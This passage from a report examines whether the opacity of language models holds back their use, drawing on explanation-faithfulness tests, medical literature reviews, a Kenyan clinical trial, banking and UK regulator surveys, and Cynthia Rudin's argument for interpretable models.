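The first measures how far the probability falls when the researchers remove those words, so a high score is good. The second measures how far it falls when they keep only those words, so a low score is good.

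In the earlier loan example, the model gave "decline" a probability of 90% when the application contained both "unemployed" and "overdue", 50% with "unemployed" alone and 40% with "overdue" alone. Suppose an explanation attributes the decision only to "unemployed". Removing that word lowers the probability by 90 − 40 = 50 points, which is a good score for comprehensiveness. Keeping only that word lowers it by 90 − 50 = 40 points, which is a bad score for sufficiency. An explanation passes a third test in the same review if removing the most important word changes the answer. This one passes if "approve" is the only alternative, because the probability of "decline" falls to 40%. The explanation therefore does well on two tests and badly on one, and the review gives no rule for combining the results.

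Other tests check whether an explanation stays the same when someone rewords the input slightly. Herrera treats this stability as a stand-in for faithfulness. Instability is good reason to distrust an explanation, but a stable explanation can still be worthless. For example, a program that always attributed the decision to the first word of an application would be perfectly stable as long as the rewording kept the words in order.

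Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful if the model also answers harder follow-up questions correctly. This confuses correctness with faithfulness. A model that declined a loan because of the applicant's postcode could still answer every question about their debts correctly. Most of the nine automatic evaluation methods in the review have a similar limitation because they grade the quality of a model's answers or conversation.

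Planted hints avoid part of the problem, but only for causes that the researchers thought to plant.

### Do the conclusions hold for current models?

The conclusion about how much computation explanations require almost certainly applies to the largest models, since they have far more weights than BERT or GPT-2. The lack of an agreed test for faithfulness also doesn't depend on the model.

Findings about what happens inside a model are less likely to carry over to other models. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite research showing that GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 encode bias differently and respond differently when researchers intervene. They conclude that each leading model needs its own analysis, and that researchers may understand such models only partly until the methods require fewer resources. A study of GPT-2 can suggest where to look in a newer model, but a hospital shouldn't assume it works the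 same way. The review's evidence that advanced models struggle with logic is also dated, because it comes from GPT-4, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2.

The surveys' treatment of chain of thought is the most out of date. Zhao et al. and Palikhe et al. classify it as a prompting technique, and in the studies behind the September version's two examples, researchers prompted GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 to reason in steps. Developers now train many models to reason at length whether or not the user asks. A model's chain of thought can therefore depend on what its developer rewarded or penalised, as in the small training run with Gemini 4 Argon that Google reported in 2026. A bank can't tell from the prompt what the developer rewarded or penalised.

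## What do reviews of language models in medicine find?

The surveys of explainability research mostly assert that opacity holds language models back. Some reviews of medical studies come closer to providing evidence, because they count the problems that researchers report. Opacity is usually among those problems, but researchers report wrong answers much more often.

### A review of 42 reviews

*Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, 2026) is an umbrella review, or a review of other reviews. It covers 42 systematic reviews that reported concerns about language models or other generative AI in health care, drawn from seven databases last searched in February 2026. Fifteen dealt with ChatGPT alone, 15 with two or more language models and 12 with AI more broadly.

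They sorted the concerns into seven themes and the themes into three groups. Technical concerns came up most, followed by ethical, legal and societal ones, and then costs. Their table breaks the numbers down by medical profession, and adding up its rows gives the number of reviews that raised each theme:

| Theme | Group | Reviews, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Law, ethics and safety | Ethical, legal and societal | 41 |
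| Data quality and reliability | Technical | 39 |
| Performance and capability | Technical | 34 |
| Human interaction and social impact | Ethical, legal and societal | 28 |
| Transparency and reproducibility | Technical | 23 |
| Technical operation | Technical | 10 |
| Costs | Costs | 7 |

Just over half of the reviews raised transparency and reproducibility, which ranked fifth of the seven themes. The technical group came first partly because it contains four themes and the ethical group only two. The most common single theme was law, ethics and safety.

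The figure of 23 probably overstates how many reviews complained about opaque models, because the theme also covers models that give different answers to the same prompt and researchers who don't publish their prompts. One review of neurosurgery found that about a quarter of papers didn't disclose their prompts. Yarar and colleagues cite only six of the 42 reviews for the term "black box", and they class three of those six as reviews of deep learning or AI in general.

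The team's search terms included "concern", "barrier" and "obstacle", and the most common reason they rejected a review at the last stage was that it didn't address concerns. So 23 out of 42 is the share among reviews that list worries about AI, and the share among all medical reviews of language models could be much lower.

The reviews are poor. Yarar and colleagues graded them with AMSTAR-2, a 16-question checklist for assessing the methods of systematic reviews. Forty scored "critically low" and the other two "low". Fewer than one in five had even a partial plan written before the search began, and fewer than one in five checked the studies they included for bias. Readers therefore can't tell which studies the reviewers missed or misread, though the concerns the reviews raise may still be valid. Many reviews also didn't identify their studies properly, so Yarar and colleagues couldn't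 work out how often several reviews relied on the same study.

### What "explainability" meant in 247 studies

Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed what researchers had measured rather than what worried them. From 25,156 records, they kept 247 studies that tested a language model in health care and reported a numerical result. They sorted the measurements into categories based on the Japanese government's AI guidelines for businesses. Accuracy was by far the largest category, with 143 studies (57.9%). Explainability had 15 (6.1%), privacy had two and security had none.

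Even 15 is probably too many. The explainability category takes in measures of readability, transparency, visibility, understandability and clarity. A common measure of readability is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\cdot\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\cdot\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

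The readability formula depends only on sentence and word length. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" get the same grade, although the second could be an overdose. Patients benefit from readable advice, but the grade doesn't explain why the model recommended the tablets. It's unclear if any of the 15 studies tested whether anyone could know a model's reasons.

Matsuoka and colleagues also calculated an average score for each category, on a scale from 0 to 1, and explainability got 0.69. That score may largely reflect how easy the models' answers were to read, so a hospital manager who saw only the number might overestimate how well the models explain themselves.

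Other categories have the same problem. Fairness and inclusiveness came second with 93 studies, but the category includes ratings of how concise or comprehensive an answer was. GPT-5 mini, a language model, did the sorting, and the team didn't compare the model's choices with a person's. An automated check found that 98.9% of the values had gone into the category that their type of measurement implied. This shows that the sorting was consistent, but not that the categories fit the measurements, since a program could consistently put every readability score under explainability.

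The count could also be too low because it includes only numerical results. It would leave out a study in which doctors discussed a model's reasoning in interviews.

### Wrong answers, secret data and black boxes

*Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It covers 89 studies from 2022 and 2023 of models that patients could use themselves, for example to ask about an operation. One researcher read the studies line by line and gave each limitation a label, called a code. He arranged the codes in a tree with two main branches, one for the model's design and one for its output. A second researcher helped him check that the codes were applied consistently.

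Incorrect answers appeared in 78 of the 89 studies and incomplete ones in 68. In 46 studies, the authors noted that the model wasn't designed for medical use, and in 36 they noted that its developer hadn't disclosed where the training data came from. The team applied the label for black-box algorithms, which it defined as "non-explainable AI", to only 12 studies.

Authors reported wrong answers more than six times as often as they raised the black-box problem. They mentioned undisclosed training data three times as often as the black-box problem, which suggests that they noticed secrecy more than complexity. Nine of the 12 studies coded for the black-box problem also mentioned undisclosed data, so fewer than half of the 89 studies raised either problem.

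Busch and colleagues write that limited access to a model's algorithms and data is widely recognised as a significant barrier to its use in health care, and they cite one source for this. Their own results don't test this claim, because they counted statements in studies and had no data on which hospitals adopted a model.

### What can a count of mentions show?

In Busch and colleagues' review, 12 of 89 studies mentioned opacity, which shows how often researchers thought it was worth writing about. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made up about 80% of the models reviewed, and GPT-4 was just as opaque in the studies that didn't mention it. Researchers know that a model is a black box before they start, but they have to test it to find out how often it gives wrong answers. They might discover, for example, that ChatGPT wrongly tells patients to stop eating before a bone scan.

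Of the 89 studies, 77 did not mention opacity, which would be odd if it were researchers' main concern. But a count of mentions doesn't measure how much opacity affects patients or whether it stops hospitals from using a model. Hospitals might differ in whether they consider opacity at all, and one might reject a model solely because nobody can explain its advice.

Authors also list a model's limitations without meaning that doctors should avoid it. Busch and colleagues note that many authors were optimistic about using language models in clinical practice, even though nearly 90% of the studies reported wrong answers. *Implementing Large Language Models in Health Care* (Li, Fu and Python, 2025) found that only 24 of 270 studies reported negative results for clinical use. A passing remark that a model is a black box is therefore weak evidence that opacity is a barrier.

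The counts also depend on the rules for counting. Busch and colleagues counted bias only if a study had found it, not if it was merely raised as a possibility, which left six studies. It's hard to see how that rule could apply to opacity. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* (Fareed, Fatima and colleagues, 2025) sorted papers on ethics by issue and put seven under bias and fairness and four under transparency and explainability. It seems to list each paper under only one issue, so a paper about bias with a long discussion of transparency would not add to the transparency count. This review is also one of the 42 in the umbrella review, so it isn't separate evidence.

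Asking health workers directly avoids some of these problems. *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) surveyed 335 health professionals and found that 75.5% were concerned about errors in decisions, 73.1% about bias, 55.8% about privacy and security, 51.3% about relying on the technology too much, and 45.7% about a lack of transparency.

| Source | Errors or accuracy | Opacity |
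|---|---|---|
| Yarar and colleagues, 42 reviews | 81% (performance) | 55% (transparency and reproducibility) |
| Busch and colleagues, 89 studies | 88% (incorrect answers) | 40% (undisclosed data), 13% (black box) |
| Matsuoka and colleagues, 247 studies | 58% (measured accuracy) | 6% ("explainability") |
| *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, 335 people | 76% (errors) | 46% (lack of transparency) |

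Errors or accuracy rank first in every row, ahead of opacity, which is decent evidence for that order. The size of the gap is much less reliable, because the figures for opacity range from 6% to 55% depending on what the researchers counted and how they labelled it.

*Investigating expectations and needs regarding the use of large language models* (2026), a questionnaire survey, reverses the order. It reports that the biggest concern of physicians and students at Bavarian university clinics was low trust in "black-box" diagnoses. The wording may explain part of the difference, because a doctor who distrusts the diagnoses mainly because they are often wrong could also agree with it. But the result should still be taken seriously, because doctors who must answer for a diagnosis may care more about the reasons behind it than researchers grading a chatbot's answers do. Their concern does not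 by itself show whether they avoid the models.

### Older models and exam questions

Most of this evidence concerns models that developers have long since replaced. Busch and colleagues searched for studies in January 2024, and Matsuoka and colleagues in January 2025. Of the 42 reviews in the umbrella review, 36 came out in 2023 or 2024, and the studies they cover are older still. Current general-purpose models are much better at medical tasks. In June 2026, Dennstädt reported in *Medicine* on a study in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

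Better models should make fewer mistakes, so authors should report fewer wrong answers. Nobody has made the models correspondingly easier to understand. If Busch and colleagues repeated their count today, opacity might well rank higher simply because errors had become rarer.

Newer reviews still mention opacity. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* (2025), another review of reviews, warns that the models' black-box nature undermines trust and makes them harder to validate for clinical use. A September 2026 review, *Large language models in healthcare*, lists limited interpretability alongside hallucination, bias and accountability. Neither passage measures the effects of opacity.

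A bigger weakness is that most studies don't involve patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help find and sort 4,609 clinical studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Simulated scenarios were used in 1,857 studies and exam-style tasks in 1,704. The other 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance and then track the outcomes.

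An exam can test whether a model knows the right drug, but not whether the model's opacity matters on a ward, because nobody has to act on an exam answer or justify it to a patient's family. The share of studies using real patient data seems to be growing. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* found a share of about 23%, and reports that an earlier review of 519 studies by Bedi and colleagues found 5%, although the two reviews may have defined it differently. In *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (2026), 13 studies (31.7%) used real patient data to compare a model with clinicians.

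### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials so far, which took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without help from GPT-4o. The model read each officer's notes during the consultation and showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern.

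The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. Failure included cases where symptoms persisted and the patient came back. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the model reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. Officers with the model wrote better notes, and an independent review linked no serious harm to the model, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

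A panel of doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice in 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Opacity may have made some of them hesitate, but the figures would look the same if they had disagreed with the advice or run out of time.

The trial shows that researchers can learn a lot about an opaque model's effects on patients without knowing its reasons. It can't show whether knowing the reasons would have helped, because that would require giving two groups of officers the same alerts and letting only one group see why the model raised them. Researchers would also need explanations they knew to be faithful, which current methods can't guarantee.

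### When is it enough to check the answer?

Researchers can gather evidence of a language model's accuracy without knowing how it produces its results. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026) covers 31 studies, and in 29 of them researchers compared a model's recommendations with the decisions of a tumour board, a panel of specialists who plan a patient's cancer treatment. The board can be wrong too, but its decisions give researchers something to measure the model against. Some reviews wrongly treat the lack of an explanation as a lack of evidence. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* (2025), for example, argues that because neither a model nor its developer can trace how it produced a result, there is "no evidence to back up the accuracy of the results".

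A doctor treating a single patient can often do without a model's reasons if she has something reliable to check its answer against. One example is a discharge summary, which describes what happened during a hospital visit. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote summaries of 100 emergency visits. Only 33% of the summaries had no errors. The model invented something in 42% and left out something clinically relevant in 47%. In one case it filled a blanked-out part of the record with "headache".

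Suppose a doctor gets that summary. She checks the patient's record, finds no mention of a headache, deletes the word and signs the summary. The developer would like to know why the model wrote "headache", but the answer would make no difference to this patient.

Checking takes time, though. A doctor can fairly easily spot an invented headache in a summary, but has to know the record well or reread it to notice that a heart murmur is missing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined the results of studies in which clinicians worked with language models. The clinicians' documentation improved, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%, and the three studies that measured time found no overall saving. The team recommends software that shows how uncertain the model is and makes its output easier to verify. This would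 add transparency at the interface level.

Not knowing the reason for a model's advice matters more when the doctor has nothing to check the advice against. Artsi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each case with 32 different social profiles while keeping the clinical details the same. For patients described as LGBTQIA+, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as was clinically justified. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with a high income.

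Suppose a woman arrives with chest pain and a racing heart, and her record mentions her wife. The model recommends a mental health assessment. That could be good advice, since panic attacks and heart problems both cause these symptoms. The doctor can't look up the right answer, and by the time the diagnosis is clear, it may be too late to treat a heart problem. The doctor needs to know whether the recommendation came from the symptoms or from the word "wife". If the doctor asks for an explanation, it may include only the racing heart, just as the explanations from the models given planted hints often left out the hint.

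She could change "wife" to "husband", run the case again several times and see whether the advice changes. This would take a few minutes, but she would have to suspect the problem first, and the advice looks reasonable. The researchers found the pattern by comparing 32 versions of each patient, while she sees only one. Her hospital could run a similar comparison before it adopts a model and warn its doctors about what it finds. She would then know to be careful with this sort of recommendation, but not whether this one was sound.

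## Does opacity keep banks, courts, governments and doctors from using these models?

Researchers who call opacity a barrier seldom ask the people who decide whether to use a language model. In finance, several organisations have asked them, and bankers are more willing to accept an opaque model than the literature suggests.

FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 63% would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. Only 10% said that AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their bank, but 76% expected it to within five years. 18% had fully operational, embedded processes for governing their AI models, and the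 other 82% did not. Since 63% and 82% add up to 145%, at least 45% of the executives must both be open to less transparent AI and work at a bank without such processes.

### What the 63% agreed to

Accounts of the survey word this result differently. EconoTimes writes that the executives "would consider" such a model. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes them as "willing to use" one, and *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) says they "would choose" it. The mildest wording, "would consider", is the safest to rely on, because an executive can consider a model and still turn it down.

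The question also assumes that the opaque model performs better. A bank has to find that out for itself in practice, and it's harder to tell whether good test results will last when nobody knows what produced them. Executives who said yes agreed to give up some transparency for a high enough return. The other 37% didn't agree even when told to assume better performance, so opacity may well be an obstacle for some of them.

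None of these accounts is specific to language models or to a particular task. According to SAS (2026), banks mostly use AI to assess credit risk (63%) and to manage their assets and liabilities (55%), which means balancing what they own against what they owe. An opaque model that manages the bank's own money mainly puts the bank at risk, while one that refuses loans also affects applicants, who may want to know why. An executive could reasonably accept an opaque model for managing the bank's money but not for refusing loans, but the survey gives one figure for both.

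Sponsorship may have affected the results too. SAS sells software for governing AI, and ITPro's *Public trust has become the new currency for AI innovation* (2025) reported that SAS was planning a new product of this kind. On 8 October 2026, two weeks before it published the survey, SAS announced that its AI Navigator was available on Microsoft's marketplace. Both companies benefit if banks believe they are adopting AI quickly and governing it badly.

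Sponsors can influence a survey's questions and headlines, though that is no reason to think the executives answered dishonestly. "Fully operational" and "embedded" is also a strict standard, which a bank with good rules for most of its models could fail. UK regulators used a looser standard in their own 2026 survey, where 94% of firms that answered the full questionnaire had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards. SAS itself had announced in September that banks were ahead on AI governance, which is consistent with the survey's results if other industries are worse.

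Gibson reports that 82% of the executives' organisations use generative AI, the category that includes language models, for decision-making. That figure could cover both a language model that summarises an applicant's accounts for a loan officer and one that approves the loan. Only 10% of the organisations have AI of any kind making autonomous decisions at scale, so a person presumably still makes most of the decisions.

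### How well do firms understand what they use?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly survey UK financial firms about AI. In the 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, while 34% reported a "complete understanding". Firms lacked a full understanding largely because they had bought models from other companies.

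These figures cover all AI. Foundation models, the category that includes language models, made up only 17% of uses in 2024. Almost a third were gradient boosting models, which combine many small decision trees and are common in tasks such as credit scoring. Since nobody completely understands a large language model, the 34% who claimed complete understanding were probably thinking of simpler systems, or meant that they knew what a product did and how to run it. Of the firms using AI, 81% had some method for explaining it, most often a ranking of the inputs or Shapley values. Those methods are much better at explaining a credit score than a page of text.

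The mix had changed a lot by the next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms used AI and that generative AI made up 56% of their AI systems. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems, but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, meaning they had a large impact on the business.

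Poor understanding of these systems has not stopped firms from using them, even for important work. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese finance news article that draws on a Financial Times report. Suppliers could fix part of the problem by sharing their test results.

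### Opacity against the other obstacles

In 2024 the regulators asked 118 firms how far various things constrained their use of AI. Adding up the answers gives the last two columns:

| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small | Large or medium | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% | 51% | 81% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 25% | 32% | 24% | 57% | 81% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 54% | 79% |
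| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 52% | 62% |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12% | 22% | 17% | 34% | 51% |

The Bank of England ranked transparency third among the constraints that don't come from regulation, behind safety and skills. If small constraints are excluded, transparency ranks second. The top four are practically tied on that measure, because a gap of three points is only three or four firms.

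This survey is the best evidence from finance that opacity gets in the way. More than half of the firms called opacity a large or medium constraint, and neither a software company nor a critic of AI ran the survey. But 75% of the same firms were already using AI, so for most of them opacity limited how they used AI rather than keeping them from using it. The question also covered all AI, and firms that mainly used decision trees may have had less trouble with transparency than firms that now mainly use language models.

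DIGIT reports that 40% of respondents to a 2026 survey named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on their use of AI from outside suppliers, and 34% named limited transparency. Some of that opacity comes from suppliers keeping information secret.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) has a wider sample of 628 organisations, made up of financial firms, companies that sell AI, and regulators. They chose the main risks of AI from a list:

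| Risk | Financial firms | AI vendors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 74% | 65% | 80% |
| Hallucinations and unreliable output | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Loss of human oversight | 55% | 51% | 42% |
| Opacity and lack of explainability | 37% | 43% | 56% |
| Legal, contractual and copyright risk | 36% | 34% | 27% |

Financial firms cited unreliable output as a concern almost twice as often as opacity. Regulators were much more concerned about opacity than firms were, probably because they need an explanation to check whether a firm followed the rules, while a firm may be satisfied with good output. Only half of the firms said they used any method for explaining their models, and vendors rated more than half of their financial clients as having little or no expertise in such methods.

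In a separate question on the same questionnaire, firms reported what made AI hard to adopt. They most often named a shortage of AI talent (41%) and poor or missing data (40%), followed by money and resources (29%), technology (28%), difficulty measuring the benefits (24%) and regulation (23%). Opacity isn't among these six answers, so if it was an option, at most 23% of firms can have chosen it, fewer than chose money and resources.

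Opacity looks like a much weaker barrier in the Cambridge survey than in the UK survey, but the two surveys asked different questions. UK firms rated the size of each constraint, so they could call opacity a medium constraint without considering it one of their main problems. Firms in the Cambridge survey had to pick it out. Most firms seem to recognise opacity as a problem when asked about it, but fewer would bring it up themselves.

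Legal responsibility is harder to separate from opacity. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators but only 18% of firms would hold the financial firm mainly responsible when AI causes harm. A bank that may be held responsible for a supplier's model has a good reason to want to know how it works. In the FT Longitude survey, 77% of executives gave regulation or compliance as a main or contributing reason for limiting autonomous decisions, slightly fewer than the 79% who cited distrust of their data. Some of these compliance concerns may stem from opacity, because a bank that must give reasons for refusing a loan has a compliance problem if it can't find them.

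Bankers don't agree on how much regulation holds them back. *Banking insights* (2026), from the consultancy Grant Thornton, reports that half of bank executives say governance and compliance already limit what they get from AI. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that UK firms told regulators the current rules don't block safe adoption, though they wanted more practical guidance. The firms' answer deserves some weight, because any that wanted looser rules had good reason to complain. Both reports can be right if the rules slow down particular uses of AI without stopping banks from using it in general.

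All these questionnaires provide more information about users than about non-users. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI, compared with about 75% in the regulators' 2024 sample. Larger firms adopt AI much more often, which probably explains much of the difference. The questionnaires could easily miss a small mortgage broker that abandoned a chatbot because it couldn't explain its advice.

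### Helping with a decision and making it

Many firms have adopted AI, but few let it act with little supervision. Of the 105 UK firms that completed the full 2026 questionnaire, 80% had AI agents, and the same share used them to support people's decisions. Agents are systems that can carry out several steps of a task by themselves, today usually with a language model choosing the steps. DIGIT reports that 46% of the firms had agents that could act within fixed rules and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for some actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little supervision.

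No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers. Writing to customers automatically was more common, with 16% of firms already doing it and 34% either doing it or planning to. According to ifeng Finance (凤凰网财经), JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades.

The 2% is compatible with FT Longitude's 10%, because the executives were describing credit and risk decisions by any kind of AI, including conventional scoring programs, while the UK figure covers only agents. Both figures suggest that autonomous decisions are still unusual. The executives' 76% is a forecast, and bankers who expect autonomous decisions in five years may not yet have plans to introduce them.

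Cambridge's figures on tasks fit this pattern, although they cover all AI and include pilots. Among financial firms, 79% use AI to automate internal processes, 75% use it for software engineering and 74% for customer support, while 54% use it to model credit risk. In workshops with banks and supervisors described in the report, participants saw little appetite for generative or agentic AI in high-stakes uses.

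Language models also do important work. In the UK in 2024, firms rated 12% of their foundation-model uses as highly material, not far below the 16% for AI as a whole. Retail banking accounted for 18% of these highly material uses. Noto reports that UBS has since given its staff more than 12,700 personal AI agents, though their importance depends on how much employees rely on them.

It is also unclear how far opacity explains firms' caution. JPMorgan restricts outside agents' access to its systems for security reasons, but uses its own AI models to prevent fraud. The 凤凰网财经 article warns that AI trading programs might manipulate prices by reacting to each other, that many might buy or sell on the same signal, and that one supplier's faulty update could hit several firms at once. Explaining each trade wouldn't remove any of these risks. The workshop participants also said firms were cautious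 because some supervisors had not yet issued detailed guidance.

### Courts, public agencies and clinics

None of these questionnaires covers judges, civil servants or doctors, who may not think like bankers. A bank can weigh an opaque model's profits against its losses, but a judge has no comparable gain to weigh against a sentence she can't justify.

In the UK regulators' 2024 survey of financial firms, foundation models made up 29% of the AI uses in legal departments, a higher share than in any other part of the business. Much legal work consists of reading and writing, and a lawyer who has a model summarise a contract can check the summary against the contract. This is weak evidence about courts, where the riskier use would be deciding a case. Opacity alone doesn't keep a tool out of court, since US judges already see scores from COMPAS even though its workings are secret. But COMPAS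 isn't a language model, and the judge still passes the sentence.

Adoption figures for "AI in government" can be even harder to interpret than those for finance. Rystrøm and colleagues divide government systems into five types: hand-coded rules, "glass-box" models, black-box models, general-purpose models such as chatbots, and agents. Widely cited papers have called all five "AI". So an agency that uses a hand-coded benefits calculator and one that lets a chatbot advise claimants could both count as adopters, even though an expert can read the calculator's rules.

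Public agencies also need people who can buy, install, maintain and oversee a system. If an agency rejected a closed model to keep its records confidential and then ran an equally complex open-weight model, the barrier would have been confidentiality, not complexity. Opacity did not stop New York City from launching its MyCity chatbot.

In medicine, the questionnaire of 335 health professionals recorded their concerns, but a doctor who is concerned about transparency can still use a model to draft letters. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers followed most of the reviewed alerts at least in part, despite the model's opacity. But they were already taking part in a trial, so the result can't show how many clinics would refuse to use such a system.

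### Blocked, confined or carried unseen?

Opacity has not kept the financial industry as a whole from using these models. In the Cambridge survey, 71% of firms were adopting generative AI, though that figure appears to include pilots. These firms didn't need to understand their models first. Opacity may still have stopped individual projects, or deterred firms that don't answer surveys about AI.

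More plausibly, opacity helps confine language models to lower-risk work. Firms keep agents away from payments and trades, and more than half of UK firms called transparency a large or medium constraint in 2024. But unreliable answers, weak security and unclear rules would also make firms cautious, and firms in the Cambridge survey worry more about unreliable answers than about opacity. If models became much more accurate and stayed just as opaque, many banks would probably give them more to do. The 63% in the FT Longitude survey is some evidence for this, although the question was hypothetical.

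There is also decent evidence that banks are taking on risks they can't see properly. Gibson and SAS report that 92% of the executives knew of at least one large language model developed or running in their institution outside the formal governance rules. EconoTimes says "AI model" rather than "large language model", which would make the finding less specific. On average, 20% of models were outside the rules. In the UK, only about half of firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. Competition may make this worse. In another FT Longitude survey, for the deal-software company Datasite, 62% of 1,000 dealmakers considered it indefensible to leave complex deals to human judgement alone.

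A model outside the rules isn't necessarily doing harm, but these firms may underestimate the danger of uses they have classed as low-risk, even though many of them worry about false output. Suppose a bank allows a language model to summarise loan applications but not to decide them. The model leaves out a letter showing that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake. The loan officer, who has forty applications to get through, reads only the summary and refuses the loan. The bank could still truthfully report in a questionnaire that a person makes all its credit decisions.

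Banks could measure how much opacity matters by recording every proposed use they reject and why. They could also ask their staff to choose between an opaque model and an explainable one with the same error rate, then raise the explainable model's error rate until staff switch to the opaque one. This would show how much accuracy staff would give up for an explanation. Asking only about a black box that performs better wouldn't show that.

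## Must a model be explainable before it is used for high-stakes decisions?

Most of the bankers in the FT Longitude survey would consider giving up some transparency for better performance. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this trade-off is rarely necessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes.

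### The case for readable models

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, as LIME's formula does. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so it must go wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the reader can't tell which one.

Even a simple model that always matches a black box's outputs can mislead people about how the black box works. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a secret risk-scoring tool used in US courts, and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a tool that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

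She also denies that black boxes are generally more accurate. On structured data (tables of meaningful entries such as age or income), she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped much more, because it let the team find and fix errors in the data.

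COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a rule list that software learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The two had similar error rates. To find such a list, the software searches for the rules *f* that make this sum as small as possible:

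$$\frac{\text{mistakes}}{n}+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

Here *n* is the number of past cases and the size is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. A list of three rules with a 34% error rate would score 0.37, which is better than the 0.39 for a list of eight rules with a 31% error rate.

Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, and a defendant who can't see the calculation is unlikely to spot it.

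Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of the rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She accepts that some problems may need a complete black box, but says she has never encountered such a problem in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

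The claim about accuracy is the strongest part of this argument, at least for decisions like bail and credit scoring. The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that imitate the model. A bank can learn something true about a black box without imitating it, for example by changing an applicant's postcode to see whether the answer changes. Rudin objects that such tests don't show a judge or a loan officer how to weigh facts the model never saw. COMPAS, for instance, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. Her objection is a good reason to want more than one test, but it doesn't make a test's result false.

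Hatherley and colleagues defend after-the-fact explanations by pointing out that scientists learn from models that are strictly false. A doctor who can predict how a change in the patient's data would change the output understands something useful, even if she can't describe the computation. This reply is fair as long as she also knows where the explanation stops matching the model, which she usually doesn't.

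### Does the argument carry over to free text?

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but thinks that in many fields language models have removed the choice she relied on: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He doesn't test this claim, and whether it's true depends on what the language model is for.

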